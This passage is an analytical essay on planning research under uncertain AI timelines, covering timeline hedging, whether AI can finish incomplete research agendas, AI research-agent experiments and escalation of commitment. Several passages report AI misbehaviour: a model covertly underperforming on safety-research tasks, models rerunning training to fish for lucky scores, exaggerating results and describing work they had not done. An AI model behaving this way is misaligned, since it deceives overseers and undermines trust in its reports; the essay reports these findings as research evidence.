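If Ord is right that the best option is often several times better than the second best, some projects would clear even the highest of these bars. But "about half the time" is a guess at how many do, and that share depends at least as much on how fast the field grows as on the date. The adjustment is also too harsh on some slow work. A project that nobody else will take up will be just as neglected in five years, and a book that recruits newcomers is one reason the field grows.

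Some of the largest benefits of slow projects come from compounding growth. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. If it had grown from a single member at a constant percentage rate, it would have had only 100 members at the halfway point, so a deadline twice as early would have left it with 99% fewer members. Founders tend to cite organisations that survived, so this example is weak evidence about the average new one.

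In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that some kinds of work are more valuable early and others late. The reasons he considered included growth and serial depth (the number of steps that must be done in sequence).

### Working on the worlds where it helps

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives one argument for preparing for late AI and another for preparing for early AI. If humanity will almost certainly fail when AI comes early, effort is better spent on later dates, when it has a chance. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, and should then concentrate on that, which Delaney calls "firefighting".

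The two arguments are compatible because both follow from the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's spending model. On that curve, a little extra work raises the chance of success, Q, in proportion to Q × (1 − Q). The table applies this to a hypothetical optimist and pessimist.

| | Early AI | Middle | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's chance of success | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Relative effect of extra work | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
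| Pessimist's chance of success | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Relative effect of extra work | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

If all three dates are equally likely, the optimist's work achieves over four times as much when aimed at early AI instead of late AI, while the pessimist's work achieves 24 times as much when aimed at late AI instead of early AI. They should therefore choose opposite programmes even though they agree about timelines. The pessimist would have to think early AI more than 24 times as likely as late AI before switching, so an ordinary revision of a forecast would not change the pessimist's choice.

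### What people can foresee and whom they can influence

Neglectedness also favours preparing for early AI, since fewer people will have had a chance to work on safety by then. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, kokotajlod (2020) asked colleagues whether this was a reason to act as if timelines were short. Delaney adds that few people outside the field take the possibility of very early AI seriously, so people who take it seriously have unusual influence.

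AGI is also easier to predict if it arrives soon, because it will probably resemble today's systems and come from an already known company. On this basis, Simeon Campos, writing about AI governance soon after the release of ChatGPT, listed separate strategies for AGI before and after 2030. He was 85% confident that if AGI came before 2030, it would come from an organisation already trying to build it. He therefore recommended working directly with the companies and reaching senior researchers, because governments would probably be too slow.

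If AGI came later, Campos expected that more companies and some governments would have joined the race, and that China would be more likely to lead it. He thought general recruitment, cooperation with governments and building a community of safety researchers in China looked more promising in that case. He was 90% confident that general recruitment was a better strategy if AGI arrived after 2030 than if it arrived earlier. Such percentages express confidence about which timeline favours a strategy, but not how much better the strategy would be on that timeline, so a funder can't use them directly in an expected-value calculation.

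Long timelines have advantages for some people. Delaney points out that many AI safety researchers are young and will have more senior positions if AI takes another 15 years. Someone who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen might also do better to prepare for a later one. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important project of all with ten.

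Delaney finds the arguments for short timelines somewhat stronger overall and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. For an exponential forecast, that is about half the median, so a median of 15 years gives 7.7 years. A planner who treated this as a fixed deadline would wrongly drop the funder's slow programme, as did the earlier planners who relied on a single date. Delaney concedes that the rule is very simplistic and that people should in theory weigh their impact across all possible dates.

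### Why a field can hedge while each person specialises

Campos also argued that people who expect AGI before 2030 should tolerate riskier strategies, because they have less time to try alternatives. One reader objected that such gambles look good only to someone overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution of possible timelines. Although his own timelines were short, he wanted them to fund some work suited to long timelines, such as AI safety in China.

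A field can spread its bets in this way without each person doing so. Suppose a policy adviser at an AI company and a first-year student both think early and late AI are equally likely. The adviser would produce 4 units of value by preparing for early AI if it came early, and 1 unit by preparing for late AI if it came late. The student's figures are reversed. Work aimed at one date is worth nothing if AI arrives at the other.

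| | If AI comes early | If AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits their time equally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Each specialises in what suits them | 4 | 4 |

Specialising is better whichever date is right, and it makes the choice less sensitive to forecasts. The student should keep preparing for late AI unless the chance of early AI rises above 80%, and the adviser should keep preparing for early AI unless that chance falls below 20%. Neither should change jobs because of timeline news that leaves the chance between 20% and 80%.

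The funder in the earlier example did worse by splitting the budget than by backing the slow programme alone, but that example assumed every dollar bought the same amount of progress. In a field of hundreds of people, the first few to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few to join a crowded one. That is a reason for the field to cover several timelines even if one is clearly the most likely.

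Ord recommends a portfolio of this kind to Wiblin. He accepts that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects the blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two, because he worries that everyone will make the same bet. He would put somewhat more effort into the possibility of early AI than its probability alone justifies, because the world will be least prepared then, and he thinks governments still do too little of this.

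Ord suspects that the safety field is already betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see what everyone is working on. Delaney would like someone to analyse how much of the field's effort goes towards each timeline. Without that analysis, a newcomer deciding where to specialise can't tell which timelines the field has neglected.

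## Tests of whether AI can finish research that people leave incomplete

The funder's table assigns no value to a slow programme if the deadline arrives first. A value of zero may be too low when the deadline is the arrival of AI that can do research, because the AI might finish the programme. Vladimir Nesov made this argument about AI safety in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). If people have partly developed a research agenda by the time such AI arrives, they can direct the AI to it. Otherwise they must rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing. People can therefore have good reason to start work that would take them decades, even if they expect such AI within a few years.

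Nesov mainly had in mind decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. The argument matters less for interpretability, which may have practical uses soon anyway.

In decision terms, Nesov gives unfinished work a salvage value, which is the share of a programme's value that survives if the deadline comes before the work is finished. That share depends on what AI would have done without the work. It is small if AI could have reached the same point in an afternoon, but it may be most of the programme's value if AI would never have tried that direction.

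### How much has to survive

Suppose the funder's median deadline should have been 2 years instead of 20, a tenfold error. The slow programme has a 3% chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.09, while the quick one is worth 0.50. If a share s of the slow programme's value survives an early deadline, its expected value becomes

3 × (0.031 + 0.969s) = 0.09 + 2.91s

This reaches 0.50 when s is about 14% if the quick programme salvages nothing. If the quick programme salvages the same share as the slow one, s must be 17%.

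One critic of Nesov's post guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of ten. With a salvage share of 10%, the slow programme is worth 0.38 and the quick one is still better.

The table shows the same calculation for other medians. The last column assumes that the amount salvaged is proportional to the work done, instead of being a fixed share of the whole programme however early the deadline comes.

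| Median deadline | Quick programme | Slow programme, nothing survives | Slow programme, 10% survives | Share of the whole that must survive for a tie | Share of the completed work that must survive for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.98 | Under 1% | 1% |
| 4 years | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 7% | 20% |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 14% | 55% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 8% | 58% |

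The share of the slow programme's full value that must survive for it to be the better choice never rises much above 14%, because the quick programme usually fails too when deadlines are very short. A funder who is sure that 15% would survive could therefore choose the slow programme whatever the median deadline.

But few programmes are worth as much after a week as after nine years. With a median of 2 years, a team that runs out of time has on average done only a quarter of the work, so more than half the value of that work must survive. If only a tenth survives, the slow programme is worth 0.17. A theoretical programme that states its central question in the first few months may be closer to the fixed-share case, while one that slowly assembles a long proof may be closer to the proportional case.

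### Objections to leaving work for AI

The agenda may be wrong, and the critic who guessed a factor of ten also thought that a flawed theory could do harm by entrenching bad ideas in AI research. Suppose a sound agenda would salvage 30% of the programme's value, while a mistaken one would do damage worth 10% of it. The average gain reaches 14% only if the agenda has at least a 60% chance of being sound. The critic suggested leaving less but better guidance, perhaps on research methods or how to verify results. Another commenter similarly thought the most important things to produce before the handover were a way to check an approach and evidence about whether it could work.

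AI developers may also decline to spend computing power on the agenda. One commenter argued that company leaders will largely decide what their AI researchers work on, so people with an unusual agenda should start making it credible to those leaders now. Another replied that companies sell access to models almost as good as their best, which lets outsiders pursue their own agendas. Others doubted this would last, because companies might keep their best models for themselves once the models became valuable or dangerous enough. A model 90 days behind the best could also be far weaker if progress accelerates.

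Outsiders would also have trouble matching what developers spend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Researchers' documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. This growth is encouraging for safety research in general, but it is little evidence of whether a developer would back an unfashionable theory.

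Other critics doubted that the AI would be trustworthy enough to finish the work. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. People don't need to trust the AI if they can check its finished work, but a theory whose merits are a matter of judgement is harder to check than a formal proof.

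Finally, the argument is convenient for people who already do slow theoretical work and want to continue. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the field, though not a reason to think the argument is false. In a direct test, some AI agents would receive a half-finished agenda and others only its general aim, and experts would compare the results. The 2026 experiments address the question less directly.

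### Giving agents an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' results as conference papers and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

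The agents did all the engineering, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

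The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

The human authors deliberately gave the agents no hints about promising approaches. A partly developed agenda might have helped by specifying what data would settle the question, or by giving the agents a reason to persist after a first failure. To that extent the experiment supports Nesov. But it also strengthens the objection about flawed agendas, because an agent that rarely abandons a failing approach is likely to keep following a bad agenda.

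*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment which suggests that even very good guidance may not be enough. Epoch asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It compared their methods with one that people had recently invented, which trains an AI on its own earlier mistakes and was unknown to either model.

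GPT-5.6 Sol's method, apparently copied from older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without a correction for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical training to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' write-ups exaggerated how new and useful their methods were, so people had to check everything.

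Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's full text. None of the models matched the original result. This failure matters more for Nesov's argument than the 15% figure does, because a finished paper is a much better guide than a half-finished agenda. But the experiment used only one human method, and others may be easier to reproduce.

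Epoch AI's 15% is only coincidentally close to the 14% the funder needs. It measures how much AI achieved without the human idea, whereas salvage value is how much a human contribution adds.

AI systems have also struggled with open problems in other sciences. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon experiment in which nine systems each tackled 15 problems that specialists from US national laboratories had set in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they hadn't done. The 114 is a rough figure because GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

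### Giving agents a problem and a score

Agents do much better when people have chosen the problem and a way to measure success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while one separate AI wrote and ran all the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

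Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks to see how much the results depended on having a clear score. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts didn't attempt the harder version, and might also have done worse on it.

On the ordinary tasks, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a model that loses half its efficiency without a score will make up the loss in about three months. A programme whose main contribution is a good way of measuring progress might therefore lose much of its salvage value quickly. But the quality of models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, and TasteVal did not test whether models can choose problems worth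 solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new their methods were. It found no newly invented components in them, but it found none in the human submissions either, so the result doesn't show that the models failed because they were less original than the experts.

Prime Intellect gave agents an even more precise target, which was to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, starting from 3,290. These agents also knew that a better method existed, whereas those studied by Kirgis and colleagues had no such assurance when their first ideas failed. A human team that finds good evidence that a problem is solvable may therefore leave something useful even without solving it.

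The greatest successes have been in mathematics, where AI has solved the kind of problem that researchers had not expected it to solve until about 2054. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, some with proofs that a computer can check, according to 黄 (2026), *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*.

A long-open conjecture is also research that people have left incomplete. Its proposer has stated exactly what a solution must prove, and a proof checker can reject a faulty attempt without anyone judging whether the work is interesting. By contrast, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did a bad job of deciding for themselves what would count as a good answer.

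### Which unfinished work is worth leaving

The best programmes for AI to finish are those in which people have already turned a vague aim into a precise question and found a way to check the answer. Much of agent foundations hasn't reached that point. Finding out how to make an AI willing to accept correction, for instance, is only an aim. It becomes a question that AI could settle once a researcher has written down the conditions such an AI must satisfy and asks whether any design can satisfy them all. If the conditions are wrong, however, even a correct proof won't make anyone safer.

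In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. The kind of research they did changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area, so a little human direction can make a difference. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low. *rTaste* (2026) gave models a recent paper and asked them to propose small experiments that might open a new direction. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction, and most either tested the original paper or extended it in ways that many researchers would think of. An unfinished agenda that needs only the next few obvious steps is therefore a better candidate for AI to finish than one that still needs a major new idea.

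There is also a strong case for collecting data that take years to gather. One commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of following slow processes. AI may analyse the results quickly, but it can't shorten the ten years needed to collect ten years of blood samples from the same people. Each year of collection completed before the deadline reduces the later wait by a year.

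Researchers have much less reason to finish code and routine experiments themselves, because AI can increasingly redo them cheaply. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These judgements are based on what AI could do in 2026, but salvage value depends on what it can do when the deadline arrives. More capable AI could finish vaguer programmes, but it might also choose good questions without help, and then a human head start would add little. Nesov's argument is most persuasive for a period when AI carries out research well but still chooses questions badly, and nobody knows how long such a period will last.

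A funder can leave AI a good question without running the whole slow programme. Suppose the median deadline is 2 years, and one year of work produces a precise question worth 10% of the slow programme's full value. A funder who can pay for three years of work could run the quick programme first and then spend a year on the question, for an expected value of 0.61. Working on the question first has an expected value of 0.57, and becomes the better order if the question is worth more than about 14% of that full value. Both plans beat the quick programme alone, at 0.50, and the full slow programme, at 0.38 even if 10% of its value survives a missed deadline.

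## How people and organisations keep or drop programmes

A funder can calculate when to switch programmes and still not switch. The person deciding has often chosen the current programme and spent years on it. Three case histories show what people did after an estimate behind their choice proved wrong, and controlled experiments test whether people tend to persist too long.

### MIRI moves from research to policy

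In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, began a new research programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. It hoped to find new foundations for building AI systems that would be easier to align than today's machine learning systems. The plan made sense only if the work could produce something usable before others built AGI.

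By December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress on the project but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares couldn't tell whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

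Soares said part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI seemed and how hard alignment looked. In that statement, he didn't give a date for AGI or say that MIRI's expected date had changed. The estimate that proved wrong in 2020 was therefore mainly how long the work would take, though the expected time left before AGI determined what pace counted as too slow.

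Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new approaches. The search took more than two years. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), gave several reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and some staff found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

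Shorter timelines therefore contributed to the second decision, but staff had already thought AGI might be close, and policy work now looked more promising. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median expected wait for AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one answer of 52. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarises the reasons as less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope of an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

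An outsider who saw only the decision couldn't have told whether the estimate of the programme's length or the estimate of the deadline had changed. If the deadline is exponentially distributed with a median of 9 years, a programme that needs another 10 years has a 46% chance of finishing in time. That chance falls to 10% if the programme turns out to need 30 years, or if it still needs 10 years but the median drops to 3.

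MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training staff for the new work (MIRI, 2024). This does not show that the change was right, because the results can't be compared with what MIRI would have achieved had it kept research as its priority. One MIRI researcher dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was what the organisation did best. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical work. MIRI may also be unusually willing to switch, as it has changed its main focus five times since 2000, when its founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible.

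### The Manhattan Project outlives its deadline

In 1939 physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By 1942 the leaders of the American effort feared, with little reliable information, that Germany was ahead. In March of that year Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research, told Roosevelt that an American bomb might be ready in 1944. James Conant, Bush's deputy, supported pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, because dropping any of them might unknowingly leave the Americans with a slower method.

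In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project no longer needed to hurry to beat Germany. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale.

The project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test was in July, more than six months after the end of 1944, the year Bush had named. In August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

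The leaders of the Manhattan Project had reasons to continue even without a German threat. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. By late 1944 the main plants were built or nearly built and a bomb was months away, so finishing would cost far less than starting again. Past spending may have mattered too. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face relentless investigation. We can't tell from the record how much each motive counted, or what the leaders would have done if the German threat had vanished in 1942.

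The same organisation could abandon a failing method quickly. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium made in reactors would start to react too early in Los Alamos's gun-type bomb. The laboratory gave up that design in July and within weeks reorganised around one that compressed the plutonium with explosives. The measurements were hard to dispute, and a small team was already working on the alternative.

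### One researcher leaves intelligence enhancement

The third case is one researcher's personal account, posted in an online discussion. When they first became interested in the risks of AGI, they expected it to arrive in 80 to 100 years. They studied neuroscience, hoping to enhance human intelligence substantially within 15 to 30 years.

A few years into a doctorate, they thought that AGI was much closer and that enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic institutions supported research on curing disease but obstructed attempts to raise healthy people's abilities. They left the doctorate to study machine learning, and seem to have expected AGI in 20 to 30 years at the time.

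The table uses the midpoint of each range, treating the AGI estimate as the median of an exponential distribution.

| Estimates used | Median wait for AGI | Lead time for enhancement | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | 90 years | 22.5 years | 84% |
| Only AGI revised | 25 years | 22.5 years | 54% |
| Only enhancement revised | 90 years | 62.5 years | 62% |
| Both revised | 25 years | 62.5 years | 18% |

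The AGI estimate shortened by a factor of 3.6 and the enhancement estimate lengthened by a factor of 2.8, so the ratio between them changed tenfold. Either revision alone would have left the programme with a better than even chance.

The researcher later cut their AGI estimate to 10 to 20 years and left machine learning engineering to work on AI safety. After several months studying the remaining obstacles to AGI, they cut it again to between 1 and 5 years. They now look for ways to delay the loss of control over AGI, and think the world needs about 20 more years.

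The account relies on memory, which can make a career look more orderly than it was. It also can't show what the researcher would have achieved in neuroscience, or how often people make similar moves and regret them. Someone who left a field because of a forecast that proved wrong may be less keen to write about it.

### Escalation of commitment

Experiments can avoid this selection problem by assigning people at random to different situations. In 1976 Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action or even put more into it. Staw varied whether people were responsible for the first investment and whether it turned out well, according to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which adapts the experiment for language models.

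Staw had 240 business students play a manager splitting research and development money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division received the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $10 million.

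Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, also lists a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported Staw's findings.

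Staw's students were deciding about research money, but in one sitting and with clear financial results. A research team may wait years for a result and then disagree about whether it is bad. That leaves more room for excuses, which could strengthen escalation, but it also makes continuing reasonable more often, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments on innovation managers, who make similar decisions at work, to test how an earlier mistake affects decisions about a later product. They found that having persisted with a failing project had a different effect from having abandoned a promising one too soon. A manager's last mistake may therefore influence a decision that should depend only on the current project.

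### Sunk costs

Responsibility is only one possible reason for keeping a programme. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether having already spent money is enough to make people continue. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million budget on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% to finish. In another version, the company had not yet started and an employee proposed spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

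In a second pair of groups, those told about the earlier spending estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for the others. People who have already paid for a project may therefore judge its prospects too favourably, which would affect a funder's estimates as well as the final choice.

The students might also have thought that a plane costing only $1 million would be worse than one costing $10 million. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the cost of the new project to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 agreed. But finishing the nearly complete plane required only a tenth as much further spending, so the check doesn't fully separate the effect of past spending from the effect of the low cost of finishing.

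They also ran a field experiment with real money. A university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15, or $2 or $7 less. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets each, compared with 3.3 in the two discount groups. Attendance did not differ significantly over the last five plays. Even the first result is weak, because it is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that a higher price could not reduce attendance.

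*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from earlier research. For decisions about whether to put more money into a project, the average effect was a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who has already spent money is keener to continue than about 67% of people who haven't. The results varied widely, and in one computer-based treasure hunt most players ignored what they had already spent.

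Roth and colleagues found a larger effect when a long time separated one investment from the next, which is worrying for programmes that a funder reviews every few years. The effect was not significantly smaller among people familiar with economic decisions. But most of the experiments used imaginary projects and students, and only three samples involved experienced decision-makers who weren't students.

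In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman repeated three related experiments with 659 people. The desire to avoid waste still influenced decisions in a scenario about film tickets, but the effect was about 40% smaller than in the original.

Researchers also put years of effort into a programme, but the evidence that past effort affects choices is weaker. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe an early finding that people prefer an option because they have worked harder for it, which a series of direct replications failed to reproduce. That research was about using something already earned, not deciding whether to continue a project. A scientist may find it hard to leave a field after ten years because their skills are worth more there, and these experiments don't establish that past effort is the reason.

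### Levitt's coin toss

In 2013 Steven Levitt set up a website where anyone struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) analysed 22,511 tosses about questions such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or dye one's hair, and surveyed people after two and six months.

For important decisions, people whose coin toss favoured a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to report making it than people whose toss favoured no change. They were also happier on average six months later. Assuming that the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who made the change. The estimated gain was 2.2 points on a ten-point scale for people who made an important change because of the toss, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to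 3.4. There was no clear gain after two months, or from less important changes at either date.

If the two options had been equally good for these people, neither choice should have made them happier on average. The result suggests that they had waited too long before considering a change. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) reports Levitt's rule of thumb that anyone who can't decide should choose the change.

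The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated. Many were fans of Levitt's earlier work, and all were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide. Many never answered the later surveys. The estimated gain was large for leaving a job but almost zero for going back to school, which is closer to starting a long programme. The estimate for school is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain or loss.

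The main difficulty in applying Levitt's study to research is its measure of success. A scientist who leaves a difficult programme may be happier within six months, while the people who needed its results are worse off ten years later. The study gives a scientist some reason to take a persistent wish to leave seriously, but it gives a funder much less reason to switch when a careful comparison, including the time, money and effort needed to switch, finds the options equal.

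### Stopping rules written in advance

There is some evidence that stopping rules set in advance reduce escalation. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a losing product if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. Judging people on how they made a decision rather than how it turned out also reduced escalation.

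Spending limits may work in a similar way. Roth and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with a budget became less willing to continue after spending it. But in some of Chip Heath's 1995 experiments, people who had used up their budget refused to spend more even when the extra spending would have paid for itself. None of these experiments followed a research programme over several years, so they give only indirect support for using such rules in research.

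A stopping rule can do more harm than good if it stops too many sound programmes. Suppose a slow programme is equally likely to be sound, and worth 3, or flawed, and worth 0. Of flawed programmes, 80% miss an early milestone, and stopping frees money for a quick programme worth 0.9 after switching costs. A funder who never stops the slow programme can expect 1.5.

| Share of sound programmes that meet the milestone | Expected value with the stopping rule |
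|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 |
| 80% | 1.65 |
| 66% | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.44 |
| 30% | 1.13 |

The rule helps only if about two thirds of sound programmes would meet the milestone. In the thesis experiment on the planning fallacy, only about 30% of students finished by the date they had called realistic. A funder who takes the milestone date from the team's own forecast could therefore do worse than one with no rule. The funder would do better to choose a date that most successful projects of the same kind would have met.

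The funder must also enforce the rule. If a review committee excuses half the programmes that miss the milestone, the funder loses half the gain. Staw's original result suggests that someone who didn't choose the programme should make the decision. The replications make it less certain that this helps, but it has little downside if the reviewer understands the work.

### Switching with every forecast

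Most experiments on escalation give people a project they ought to drop. Researchers can then detect people who persist too long, but not people who would abandon a good project too early, so the experiments can't show which mistake is more common in research.

Changing programmes with every forecast can be just as wasteful. The AI Futures Project's expected dates moved from 2027 to about 2030 at the end of 2025, then back to 2027 in November 2026. Suppose a funder had begun the quick two-year programme in April 2025, switched to the slow one when the dates moved later, and switched back when they moved earlier. If each switch cost a tenth of the remaining budget, the funder would have lost 19% of the budget in under a year and finished neither programme. By December 2026, a funder who had stayed with the quick programme would be four months from finishing it.

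Levitt's rule of thumb would make this worse if the funder applied it at every review. After each switch, the new programme would become the status quo, and the next unsettling forecast would be a reason to leave it.

One remedy is to switch only if the forecast stays beyond the break-even point for two yearly reviews in a row. Under that rule, the funder would have ignored the temporary move to 2030. But the rule also delays justified switches. If the deadline may be five years away and the quick programme takes two, the funder has time to wait a year for the second review. If the deadline is two years away, waiting would make the quick programme finish too late, so the funder has to act on the first review.
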